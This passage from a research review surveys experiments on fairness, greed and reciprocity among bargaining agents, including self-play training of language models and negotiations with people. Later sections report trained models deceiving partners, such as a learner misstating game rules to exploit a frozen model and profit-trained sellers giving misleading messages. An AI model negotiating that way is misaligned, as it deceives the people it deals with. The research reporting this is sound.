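The opposite mistake occurs in a more complex game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid with two coins. They must step on the "cooperation coin" together to take it, and it benefits one player more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can take the "disagreement coin". Always taking the cooperation coin gives the largest total payoff. Under a criterion that penalises inequality, the disadvantaged player can sometimes take the disagreement coin instead. An agent trained to maximise the total can mistake this for defection and punish it.

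The table gives cross-play scores for this game. A score of 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the two criteria. The agents in the last row and column can switch between criteria.

| First agent's criterion | Second agent: total | Second agent: less inequality | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

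The same two criteria score 0.12 in one seating and 0.92 in the other, probably because they conflict only when each agent's criterion favours its own seat. A favoured player trained on the total punishes its partner for taking the other coin. If the favoured player would tolerate this but its partner never takes that coin, no conflict arises. Tests of cross-play in asymmetric games should therefore report both seatings separately, since an average would hide the near-total failure in one.

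The researchers supplied the fairness criteria, so these agents did not develop fairness on their own. Stastny and colleagues also discarded some unsuccessful runs, including those in which agents trained on the total settled on (2, 2). The experiment shows how compatible different ideas of fairness are, but it provides little evidence about which ones self-interested learners would acquire.

### The cost of flexibility

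The agents in the last row and column are norm-adaptive, meaning that each has a list of acceptable criteria and can switch between them. Each starts with one criterion. If its partner appears to be following another on the list, the agent picks again at random from the list. It punishes only moves that fit none of its criteria. When one agent insists on a higher total and the other on less inequality, making only the first norm-adaptive raises the score from 0.12 to 0.91, and making only the second norm-adaptive raises it to 0.69.

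A flexible agent can end up accepting whatever its partner insists on. Suppose that in the two-option game, a flexible agent picks an option at random after every mismatch, and both agents stay with the first option they agree on. The average payoffs, excluding the early rounds, are as follows.

| | Player two is flexible | Player two insists on (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Player one is flexible | (3, 1.5) | (2, 2) |
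| Player one insists on (4, 1) | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |

Developers choosing between stubborn and flexible agents are in a game of Chicken. Each gains by building a stubborn agent if the other builds a flexible one, but two stubborn agents get nothing. Stastny and colleagues say that accepting an additional criterion leaves neither player worse off. In this example, that holds for player one only if player two is stubborn, because player one loses a point by becoming flexible against a flexible partner.

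They also derive a limit on what agents can earn together if neither is exploitable. Suppose player one's policy belongs to an equilibrium with payoffs (4, 1) and player two's to an equilibrium with payoffs (2, 2). Against each other, player one cannot average more than 2. Otherwise it could gain by switching to this policy in the second equilibrium, which would then not be an equilibrium. By the same argument, player two cannot average more than 1. The most they can average is (2, 1), for example by agreeing on each option a third of the time and failing to agree in the remaining third. An agent that does better than this with such a partner must have given up its equilibrium policy, so some opponents can exploit it.

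Permanent retaliation leads to a much worse result. If each agent punishes departures from its own convention by keeping the other's payoff as low as it can, player one always picks the first option and player two always picks the second, so both get nothing for the rest of the game.

Two impartial agents trained apart can fail to reach a deal, so a failed deal in cross-play is not evidence of greed. An even split is not clear evidence of fairness either, because a flexible agent may have agreed to it only because its partner would accept nothing else.

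### Contract negotiators that had never met

*Prosocial or Selfish?* (Sunder, Vig and colleagues, 2018) paired independently trained bargaining agents in a small study, although Stastny and colleagues wrote in 2021 that earlier studies of bargaining learners had not done this. The agents were neural networks trained to negotiate which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each side privately values every clause, with positive values adding up to 12 and negative values to −12. An offer marks each clause as in or out, and a side accepts by repeating the other's offer. If they have not agreed after 30 offers, both get a penalty.

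Selfish agents received the points they earned. Prosocial agents received their points only if the deal was optimal, meaning that both sides scored above zero and neither could gain without the other losing. They were penalised for any other deal. The researchers trained agents in same-type and mixed pairs, then tested them with partners they had not trained with. Scores in the table are fractions of 12 points.

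| Pair | Agreement | Scores | Optimal deals, of all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, trained together | 88.3% | 0.54 and 0.69 | 74.9% |
| Selfish, strangers | 59.0% | 0.42 and 0.48 | 55.8% |
| Prosocial, trained together | 96.2% | 0.65 and 0.66 | 82.3% |
| Prosocial, strangers | 98.0% | 0.51 and 0.68 | 62.6% |

The selfish agents that trained together usually agreed because one of them had learned to give in. For the tests with strangers, the researchers took the higher-scoring agent from this pair and matched it with a selfish agent that had trained with a prosocial partner. Neither of these agents had learned to back down, so the fall in agreement from 88% to 59% reflects this choice of agents as well as their unfamiliarity with each other. Two agents that had both learned to give in might have agreed far more often.

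Prosocial strangers agreed at a high rate, but more than a third of their deals were not optimal, partly because they sometimes agreed to clauses that were bad for both sides. As a share of all negotiations, they reached optimal deals only slightly more often than selfish strangers did. Their scores were also clearly less even, differing by 0.17, compared with 0.01 for the prosocial pair that trained together.

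Some tendencies carried over between partners. The toughest agent was the selfish one trained with a selfish partner, followed by the selfish one trained with a prosocial partner, the prosocial one trained with a selfish partner, and the prosocial one trained with a prosocial partner. Each agent outscored all the more generous ones, by margins of 0.06 to 0.31. This consistency would be expected of a behavioural trait, but the trait here is toughness rather than fairness. Part of the toughness was also built in, because the network decided only how many clauses to change in the other side's offer, and a fixed rule chose the changes that most improved the agent's own score.

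The researchers then asked 38 colleagues to play three rounds against each agent. The selfish agents outscored them by 0.58 to 0.44 and 0.61 to 0.39, but reached agreement in only about 73% of games. The prosocial agent trained with a selfish partner averaged 0.57, the same as its human opponents. Yet fewer than 8% of its games with people ended in a tie, and it lost by 0.50 to 0.70 to the toughest agent and won by 0.68 to 0.51 against the most generous one. The equal average is therefore specific to these participants. Participants also received an incentive for every game in which they outscored the agent, so a 5–4 win was worth more to them than a 9–9 tie, which makes this a poor setting for measuring how people and agents share when both simply want points.

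### Five agents and 346 people

Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023) used the game with books, hats and balls in a larger study at Google DeepMind, *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced conversation with explicit proposals, up to five from each side, and used no human data in training.

Most of their agents came from Policy-Space Response Oracles, a method that starts with one simple policy for each player, trains a new policy against a mixture of the existing ones, adds it to the collection and repeats. To choose a move, an agent guesses the other side's private values and simulates how the negotiation might continue. The researchers combined 16 ways of mixing the opponents with four ways of scoring simulated results, such as the agent's own payoff or the Nash product. They also trained independent learners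 by ordinary self-play.

Each participant had time for only five games, so the researchers had to choose five agents from a pool of 113. They played every pair against each other and made their choices mainly from the results:

- two "competitive" agents that earned the most against strong opponents in the pool;
- a "cooperative" agent that did best on total payoff and Nash product;
- a "fair" agent that ranked first for small payoff differences;
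- the best independent learner, which used a neural-network version of Q-learning and trained only in self-play.

The labels describe the agents' results in this pool, not their design objectives. One agent labelled competitive scored its simulations with a formula that penalises inequality. The cooperative and fair agents both used the Nash product, so they were designed to take the partner's payoff into account.

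The next table gives the average payoff of the agent in each row against the agent in each column, out of 10 points.

| | Self-play | Cooperative | Competitive 1 | Competitive 2 | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 4.85 | 7.05 | 4.98 | 5.02 | 6.96 |
| Cooperative | 5.63 | 6.67 | 4.43 | 4.32 | 6.64 |
| Competitive 1 | 3.75 | 7.19 | 4.97 | 4.66 | 6.70 |
| Competitive 2 | 3.20 | 6.84 | 5.30 | 5.04 | 6.86 |
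| Fair | 5.47 | 6.59 | 4.43 | 4.19 | 6.52 |

Two copies of the self-play learner earn 4.85 each. The random choice of who moves first guarantees that they earn the same amount, but they waste value, since two copies of the fair agent earn 6.52 each. When the self-play learner plays against the more generous fair agent, the earnings are no longer equal. The self-play learner earns 6.96 and the fair agent earns 5.47.

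The fair agent's partners earn between 6.52 and 6.96 (last column), while its own payoff ranges from 4.19 to 6.59. It is about as generous to partners that leave it little as to those that leave it much, which resembles unconditional cooperation more than tit-for-tat. It ranked first for fairness in the whole pool but not in this smaller group, where its payoff gap against the other four agents averages 1.62 points, compared with 1.49 for the self-play learner.

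### Results with people

Li and colleagues recruited 346 people and paid them ten cents per point. Of the 346, 129 played 547 games with the agents, and the other 217 played 483 games with one another. Human pairs reached a deal in 99.8% of games, and human-agent pairs in 96.2%.

| Opponent | Person's payoff | Opponent's payoff | Average | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 | 38.1 |
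| Competitive 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 | 28.1 |
| Competitive 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 | 33.1 |
| Cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 | 41.4 |
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 | 44.2 |
| Another person | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 | 48.0 |

The Nash product for human pairs is the square of their average payoff, because both players have the same expected payoff when roles are random. The fair agent came closest to the human pairs, and Li and colleagues describe the total payoffs as comparable. It also had the most unequal average result of the five, with people earning 1.41 points more than it did. This gap has little effect on the Nash product, which would rise only from 44.2 to 44.7 if the same total were split evenly. Most of the shortfall from the human pairs' 48.0 therefore comes from the smaller total.

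The comparison with human pairs may also be too favourable to the agents. The researchers excluded games that ran past a two-minute limit, which were 15.2% of games with agents and 6.3% of games between people. The agents waited about ten seconds before each move, which probably contributed to the higher rate. If the excluded games counted as zero and were equally common for every agent, the average would fall to about 5.7 for the fair agent and 6.5 for human pairs.

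Self-play results poorly predicted how the agents would do with people. The self-play learner's Nash product rose from 23.5 against its own copy to 38.1 with people, while the cooperative agent's fell from 44.5 to 41.4. Li and colleagues suggest that the cooperative agent may have adapted too closely to conventions that only agents share.

The study can show what each side earns when an agent plays a typical person, but not why, because people adjust to the agent during the game. A person who earns 7.39 may have pushed hard or may have received generous first offers. In play between agents, the fair agent also earned less than each of the other four, so its lower payoff with people is probably not just a reaction by human players.

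### How people treat an opponent they believe is AI

In the DeepMind study, the instructions called the opponent "the other player". Whether people think they are facing a machine can change the result even if the opponent behaves the same way. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested this with 2,234 participants in groups of three. At least two players had to agree on how to divide 12 points, so two could leave the third out. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but all were people. Participants didn't know which label the others saw for them.

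In groups that mixed players presented as human with players presented as AI, those presented as AI earned about 18% less per round. They were part of the final agreement slightly less often, in 83.5% of rounds compared with 88.2%, but most of the gap came from worse terms when they were included. When players presented as human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered an average of 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI" in their first proposal. The gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds, and it was about the same when the instructions said that the AI was acting on behalf of a person.

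An agent that people know to be a machine could therefore earn less than they do without being generous. To separate people's reaction to AI from the effect of the agents' behaviour, researchers could have people play both agents and other people, and present half of each group as human and half as AI. The difference in results between the labels would measure the reaction to AI, and the difference between agents and people under the same label would measure the effect of the agents' behaviour.

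Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, report mixed evidence on whether people negotiate with AI as they do with one another. They propose giving AI agents precise levels of warmth and dominance and varying who the agents negotiate with. They caution that an agent that appears warm may not have a stable disposition like a person's.

### Language models as bargaining partners

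Some studies compare people with language models without having them play each other. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three and then gave the same starting positions to groups of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from 2024. In the version with three kinds of chips, the better language model achieved 62% of the largest possible gain and people achieved 59%.

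The groups reached similar totals but traded in different ways. GPT-4o made cautious offers that gave its partners a substantial gain, and other copies usually accepted them. People's offers were more in line with fairness norms, but other people refused them more often. No group included both people and models, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would respond fairly to the model's generous offers or simply take the extra gain.

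Existing direct contests mostly measure who performs better. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which 259 people had held 1,550 negotiations with prompted language models by March 2024. The organisers offered prizes for high average performance and estimated that they needed at least 100 negotiations per agent for a reliable ranking. The contract study and the DeepMind study both had slightly more than 100 per agent, which is enough for broad comparisons but leaves little data on how an agent responds to particular kinds of offers.

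Pairing language models from different companies is a form of cross-play, even if nobody trained them to bargain. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* gives an early example, in which GPT-4 and its partner had to choose the same one of two options, each favouring a different player. The partner alternated between the options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. Alternating is a fair convention, but GPT-4 did not adopt it and so coordinated poorly.

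More recent models almost always reach a deal, but they can lose much of the surplus by taking too long. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts 9,840 times. The models agreed in 98.9% of cases, but they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and lost between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus to the delay.

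Liang and Xu found that the models' developers were a better predictor of which agent would get more of the surplus than the models' capability rankings were. The strongest influence was how patient each agent was instructed to be, which accounted for 90% of the variation their analysis could explain. An uneven result between two such agents may therefore reflect their instructions rather than a lasting trait of either model. Swapping the instructions while keeping each model in the same role would help show which is responsible.

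Trained agents may also fail when their partners change. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) warns that practice against one fixed opponent may teach a model to exploit that opponent's habits, and it leaves tests with people to future work. Even training with varied partners may not be enough if each negotiation takes place in isolation. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) put a trained negotiator in a market where rival agents competed for the same scarce deals, and its rate of successful matches collapsed. A version trained with rivals avoided this collapse but failed because the input values it received in the market differed from those it had seen in training. Researchers would have to check for such a mismatch before interpreting an agent's failed deals as greed.

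## Language models trained by self-play to divide goods

Unlike the Q-learners and neural networks in earlier experiments, which began by behaving more or less randomly, language models start with habits learned from human writing and from their training as assistants. Some of these habits look generous, and rewarding a model only for its own share tests whether those habits last.

Before any such training, offers vary widely. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models propose divisions in the ultimatum game. The average offer ranged from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta. Offers also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that the larger Llama 3.3 offered about 92% of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 20% when it advised a person facing an AI. They suggest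 that training models to be helpful may explain the offers above half. Since the same model can offer most of the money or little of it depending on the prompt, an even offer before training is weak evidence of a fair disposition.

### Two games with no way to refuse

Piche and colleagues trained several open models, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and two division games. In the first division game, Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in each of ten rounds. A hat, book or ball is worth either 1 or 10 points to each player, and both players can see both lists of values. The lists always differ, but they add up to the same total. The players can't send messages. Each states how many of each item it wants to keep.

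If the demands for an item fit within the quantity available, both players get what they asked for. If not, the game scales the demands down in proportion. Player A's share is

q × p_A / max(q, p_A + p_B),

where q is the quantity and p_A and p_B are the two demands. If A asks for ten balls and B for five, A gets 6.67 and B gets 3.33.

Suppose A and B are dividing ten hats, ten books and ten balls. A hat is worth 10 points to A and 1 to B, a book is worth 1 to A and 10 to B, and a ball is worth 10 to both. If A asks for all the hats, B asks for all the books, and each asks for half the balls, both get what they asked for and score 150. If both ask for everything, each gets five of each item and scores 50 + 5 + 50 = 105. If A asks for everything while B still asks for only the books and half the balls, A gets all the hats, half the books and two thirds of the balls, so A scores 171.7 and B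 scores 83.3.

| | B cooperates | B demands everything |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 150 / 150 | 83.3 / 171.7 |
| A demands everything | 171.7 / 83.3 | 105 / 105 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player scores more by demanding everything, whatever the other does. In the only other kind of round, the item both players value equally is worth 1 instead of 10. If the two kinds of round are equally common, each player averages 127.5 points a round when both cooperate and 82.5 when both demand everything.

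The second game, Trust-and-Split, is the one described earlier in which a coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values the coins more. The players send each other one message and then state their demands at the same time, under the same proportional rule. A player can lie about its hand, but the game reveals both hands before the next round, so the partner can respond.

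Under the proportional rule, talks can never fail, so the models have something to learn from in every round. The rule also removes the risk of getting nothing, which was the main reason earlier learners moved towards even splits. Greedy players always collect something, and the only way to punish one is to be greedy in return. The games are therefore a hard test for cooperation, and greed in them doesn't imply that the same models would be greedy in a game where players can refuse offers.

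### What ordinary self-play produces

The standard training method in these experiments was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of REINFORCE. The model plays several complete games against a current copy of itself, all from the same random starting conditions, and each player's reward is its own score. GRPO then compares a player's reward from each round onwards with the average in the other games, and makes moves with above-average results more likely.

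Every family of models that Piche and colleagues tried became greedy in all three games. The researchers relabelled the moves in the prisoner's dilemma so that the models would not recognise it. The models started above the score for mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the division games, Alibaba's Qwen models briefly scored better than greedy play before their scores collapsed. The Llama and Gemma models scored poorly at first and became greedy without any such improvement. In Trust-and-Split, the models told each other the truth about their hands but still demanded all the coins.

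The greedy pairs nevertheless earned equal payoffs on average, as identical copies must, with 82.5 each in Split No-Comm and 27.5 each in Trust-and-Split. In Split No-Comm, payoffs were equal even within each round. But greedy play wasted 35% of the potential payoff in the first game and 45% in the second, because half of every item went to the player who valued it less.

Repetition could have prevented this, since a player can respond to greed in one round with greed in the next. But demanding more immediately increases a player's reward against any partner, while holding back helps only if the partner has learned to reciprocate, which a copy of the same model has not done early in training. The fixed length of ten rounds doesn't seem to be the cause, because Piche and colleagues found no difference when they varied the length at random.

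Some researchers use a reward that makes fairness even less likely. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models by self-play on games that include splitting two dollars, and scored each game as a win, a loss or a draw. A model that gets $1.01 to its partner's $0.99 receives the same reward as one that gets $1.90. An even split and running out of time both count as draws, so a high rate of draws could reflect either even deals or failed talks. The researchers found that with ordinary self-play, nearly all negotiations soon ended with the same result, which left the models nothing to learn from.

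### From LOLA to Advantage Alignment

Opponent shaping is meant to solve the problem that neither copy has a reason to cooperate first. The best-known early method is LOLA, which Stastny and colleagues used in their work on clashing conventions. A LOLA agent simulates its partner's next learning step and adjusts its own policy so that this step benefits the agent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it learned tit-for-tat. But the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that square is about 5 × 10^19, so the method is impractical for language models.

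Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues developed for small networks and Piche and colleagues adapted to language models, avoids the simulated learning step. As described earlier, it favours moves that help the partner after the agent's own results have been good, and moves that harm the partner after they have been bad. In full, it replaces the agent's own advantage in round t with

A_t + βγ × B_t × Σ γ^(t−k) A_k,

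where A_t and B_t are the agent's and its partner's advantages in that round. The sum covers the agent's advantages in all earlier rounds k, and γ gives more weight to recent ones. The number β sets the strength of the added term. If β is zero, the method reduces to ordinary training.

The derivation assumes that the more reward the partner expects after a move, the more often it makes that move. Suppose the partner makes a move in round three that benefits the agent. If the agent treats the partner well in round five, the partner's total reward after that move goes up, and the partner becomes more likely to repeat it. If the round-three move hurt the agent, treating the partner badly in round five makes the move less likely.

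The worked round gives a sense of scale. Against a greedy partner, switching from greed to cooperation costs the agent 21.7 points and gives the partner 66.7. Piche and colleagues divided rewards by 100 and set β to 1 and γ to 0.9 for this game. If we treat the changes in this one round as the advantages, the adjusted value of cooperating is

−0.217 + 0.9 × 0.667 × S,

where S is the weighted sum of the agent's past advantages. It is positive only when S is above 0.36, so the update favours cooperation only if recent rounds went at least 36 points better than usual for the agent.

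The agent's past advantages measure how its rewards compare with those in similar games, so an agent that usually gets very little would count a slightly better deal as good treatment even if it is still unfair. The rule trains agents to reciprocate, and whether reciprocity leads to a fair division depends on the game.

Duque and colleagues proved that, under certain technical conditions, LOLA's update contains a similar product of the two agents' advantages. They also proved that the term their method adds is zero when the agents are in a Nash equilibrium. Mutual greed is such an equilibrium, so the method cannot move the agents away from it once both have fully settled there.

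Piche and colleagues therefore drew the opponent from earlier versions of the agent in about half of the games. Without these old versions, agents in Split No-Comm ended at 82.7 points, the greedy level. With β at zero, agents became greedy in all three games even when they played against old versions. A large β causes a different problem, because the product of two negative numbers is positive and agents can increase the added term by making their own results worse.

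The method requires the partner's rewards during training, but the finished agent plays without them, using only the information any other player would have.

### Results against greedy and generous partners

To see how the trained agents treat others, Piche and colleagues stopped the training and paired them with copies of themselves, unconditional cooperators and greedy agents. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and greedy agents were scripts. Scripts can't hold a conversation, so in Trust-and-Split the researchers trained cooperators on the sum of both players' scores and greedy agents on only their own scores. The next table gives average points per round. The 127.5 for two cooperating scripts comes from the calculation above.

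| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 82.5 / 82.5 | 27.5 / 27.5 |
| Cooperator with cooperator | 127.5 / 127.5 | 49.9 / 49.9 |
| Cooperator with greedy | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 / 109.8 | 41.6 / 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperator | 134.0 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |

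The Advantage Alignment agents did much better with their own copies than greedy agents did with theirs. They lost only slightly to greedy partners, while unconditional cooperators lost heavily. In Trust-and-Split, a cooperator that always demanded all the coins when it had the winning hand would have averaged 25 points against a greedy partner. The trained cooperators averaged only 17.5, so they must often have asked for less with that hand.

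These averages combine successful runs with runs that produced greedy agents. Piche and colleagues trained eight agents for each game from different random starting points, and two of the eight turned greedy in each division game. If those two earned 82.5 points playing against copies of themselves in Split No-Comm, the other six averaged about 119, or 93% of the maximum. The same calculation for Trust-and-Split gives about 46 out of 50, also 93%. Successful runs therefore came close to full cooperation, but a developer who trained only one agent would have had about a one in four chance of getting a greedy one.

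The failed runs also account for much of the apparent exploitation of cooperators. If the two greedy agents in Split No-Comm took 141.7 points and left 68.3, as the greedy script does, the other six averaged about 131 points and the cooperator 114, which reduces the gap from 31 points to about 17. In Trust-and-Split the gap disappears, with the agents scoring about 43 points and the cooperators 44. These are estimates, because individual runs may have scored differently against cooperators than the baseline agents did.

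The experiment doesn't test cross-play between separately trained Advantage Alignment agents, because each learned agent played only partners with the same run number. It also doesn't show how the agents would divide goods between players in unequal positions. Both players in these games have the same opportunities over time, and the efficient division gives them equal payoffs, so an agent that aims for the largest total would behave like one that aims for equality.

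Other language models may be harder to train this way. Piche and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 for all the successful runs. With the same settings, all three runs of Olmo 3, another open model, broke down into malformed text after about 400 training steps. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce reliable cooperation in either division game.

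### Is an agent fair if it exploits the generous?

In Split No-Comm, even the successful Advantage Alignment agents seem to take more from an unconditional cooperator than they would from a copy of themselves. If they had played tit-for-tat, both sides would have scored 127.5 points. By the estimate above, the agents scored about 4 points more than that, and the cooperator about 13 fewer.

In the agents' defence, the cooperator still benefits from dealing with them. It averages 102.7 points, above the 82.5 from mutual greed and far above the 68.3 it would get from a greedy agent. The agents also settle for less than the 141.7 they would have earned by demanding everything. If fairness requires only that both sides do better than under mutual greed, these results are fair.

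But the cooperator has done nothing to deserve a smaller share than the agent would give a copy of itself. The relevant difference is that the copy would retaliate. Agents that divide goods equally only with partners that can punish them are better described as "reciprocal" than "fair", because the division depends on the partner's power, as it did when Cao and colleagues' selfish agents met generous ones.

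Opponent shaping should lead agents to exploit unconditional cooperators to some extent. It gives an agent a reason to treat its partner well, because this affects what the partner does later. But an unconditional cooperator behaves the same way however it is treated, so the agent gains nothing by treating it well.

Another explanation, which assumes less calculation by the agents, is lack of practice. They trained only with current and earlier versions of themselves, so they may rarely have met such a generous partner. Their demands over the ten rounds would help distinguish the two explanations. If an agent starts out fair and asks for more once it sees that its partner doesn't retaliate, it is exploiting a weakness it has discovered. If it asks for slightly too much from the first round, the cause is more likely a fixed habit.

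### A new learner against a frozen agent

An agent that copes well with simple greedy partners might still have weaknesses that a learning opponent could find. To look for them, Piche and colleagues froze one agent and trained a new Qwen model against it with ordinary GRPO, rewarding the new model only for its own score.

They first used GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, as the frozen partner in Trust-and-Split, with its reasoning effort set to low. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit it. One of its tricks was to misstate the rules. When it had scissors against rock, for example, it would claim that scissors beat rock, and that it therefore valued the coins more and should get them. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, the same method produced similar exploitation after about 150 steps.

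When the frozen partner was an Advantage Alignment agent, the new learner found no comparable weakness and learned to cooperate. Its reward and training method had not changed, but cooperation was now the most profitable response. Ordinary training for profit thus produced greed against a learning copy, deception against a trusting partner, and cooperation with a partner that reciprocated.

As with learners that train against tit-for-tat, this cooperation is not evidence of a fair disposition. If the new learner later met GPT-OSS-120B and kept learning, its reward would not stop it from learning to lie. The result also covers only one kind of attacker. A stronger model, or one that used opponent shaping itself, might find weaknesses this learner missed.

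### When only one side learns

Companies that train a language model to negotiate usually care about one side's profit, and they often train it against partners that don't learn. The model can then exploit those partners' fixed habits.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model to act as a buyer. Its reward was the fraction it kept of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. The seller was a fixed copy of the original model, and the software blocked any sale below cost. Before training, the buyer opened with offers close to its budget. In the first 12 iterations it learned to open very low, and between iterations 12 and 20 many negotiations ended in deadlock. It then learned to make concessions and argue for its price, and its reward rose again.

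The sequence of greedy offers, failed talks and recovery resembles the one in Chang's self-play experiment. After talks failed, the offering side in Chang's experiment became more generous, but here the buyer kept a growing share of the surplus. The seller could insist on covering its cost but couldn't learn to hold out for more. Recovery from failed talks therefore doesn't by itself show that fairness is increasing.

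Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers based on four sizes of Google's Gemma 4, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters. The sellers trained against frozen OpenAI models and were tested against two other frozen models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. Each contract had 7 to 10 terms, including some, such as price, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The two sides can have different priorities on the other terms, so both can gain by trading one for another. The seller's reward was its own payoff, scaled from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, with a penalty of 0.3 for no deal and small penalties for formatting errors and long negotiations.

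The table compares trained sellers with untrained ones of the same size, in negotiations where both reached a deal. The learning rate sets the size of each training update. Rounding causes small discrepancies.

| Seller | Learning rate | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion | Standard | +0.024 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
| 12 billion | Standard | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
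| 31 billion | Standard | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 4.5 billion | Tripled | +0.088 | −0.055 | +0.033 |
| 12 billion | Tripled | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31 billion | Tripled | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |
| 2.3 billion | Ten times | +0.105 | −0.105 | 0.000 |

At the standard rate, most of the larger sellers' gain came from the buyer, whose loss was 88% of the gain for the 12-billion model and 93% for the 31-billion one. At the tripled rate, the buyer's loss was only 55% and 48% of the gain, and the rest came from better contracts. The reward was the same at both rates, so how much a profit-trained seller takes from its partner can depend on a technical setting with no obvious connection to fairness. However, Tabacof and Joglekar trained each seller only once, so chance could explain some of the difference.

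These figures also don't show whether training made the deals less equal. If the untrained seller had been getting less than the buyer, taking 0.07 from the buyer would have narrowed the gap. We would need to know both sides' payoffs before and after training to tell.

Training also made the sellers more likely to name specific terms in their first message. Without training, the 31-billion-parameter model did this in 26% of negotiations and the 12-billion-parameter model in 2.4%. After training at the tripled rate, these figures rose to 99.7% and 76.6%. If accepted unchanged, these openings would have given the sellers about three quarters of their possible payoff. The final deals gave them about 0.13 less, so the sellers typically asked for a lot and then conceded some of it.

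Some of what a seller learns is specific to the partners it trained with. The smallest model, trained at ten times the standard rate, scored 0.175 higher against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same family as the training buyers, than against Claude Sonnet 5. The other 2.3-billion-parameter sellers scored only 0.03 to 0.08 higher against Terra. A seller with a large gap could seem tough with one buyer and moderate with another, which is a reason to test for behavioural traits with partners from several developers.

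### Honesty under training for profit

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a buyer and a seller haggle over everyday goods such as rice or salt. The researchers trained one side in some experiments and both in others. Each side has a price limit, and the researchers varied which side knew the other's limit. In each round, both sides send a message and name a price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. A trained side's reward is its fraction of the surplus, which is the gap between the two limits, or zero if there is no deal.

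Commercial models that had not been trained for bargaining split the surplus almost equally when the buyer and seller knew each other's price limits. Two copies of GPT-5.5, for example, got 50.1% as buyer and 49.9% as seller. When only one side knew the other's limit, the less informed side got more. Buyers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that didn't know the seller's limit captured 70% of the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues say this happened because the informed side tended to concede towards the other's ambitious opening price.

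The informed side did not show the same restraint in its messages. GPT-5.2, which knew both limits, judged honesty on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being helpful even against one's own interest. A score of 2 meant withholding information without misleading anyone. The informed sides averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for all five models, so they were often misleading, though they gained little from it.

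Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B as either a buyer or a seller against a frozen, untrained partner. When only the buyer knew both limits, a trained buyer lowered the average price by about 45% of the surplus, and its honesty score fell by about 0.35. When only the seller knew both limits, trained sellers raised the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method, and their honesty scores fell by 0.44 or 0.72.

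In the more extreme case, the average price ended up above the buyer's limit. The buyer's average payoff fell from 63% of the surplus to −3%, although it could always have refused and received zero. A buyer that was also learning would have had a reason to stop accepting such deals. The result shows how far a seller can exploit a buyer that doesn't change, but not what deals two learning agents would reach.

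In the joint experiment, both sides learned, because a single model played both roles against itself and every update affected its behaviour in both. When only the buyer knew both limits, the price rose by about 19% or 22% of the surplus compared with the untrained model, depending on the training method. With one of the methods, the share of the available surplus that the players realised in this setting fell from 90% to 83%, because more negotiations failed.

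Self-play for profit therefore wasted value here, as it did in Piche and colleagues' games, and it also favoured sellers over buyers. This advantage is visible only because the researchers reported results for buyers and sellers separately. It could not appear in Split No-Comm, where the players' positions are interchangeable.

When neither side knew the other's limit, joint training lowered sellers' honesty scores by 0.24 or 0.43. Some of this drop may reflect higher asking prices rather than more deceptive language. In one negotiation over salt, the buyer's limit was $6.17 and the seller's was $4.52. The trained seller opened by asking for $7.00 and wrote that it wanted "a fair price that benefits both parties". In the second round, they agreed on $6.50, which was above the buyer's limit.

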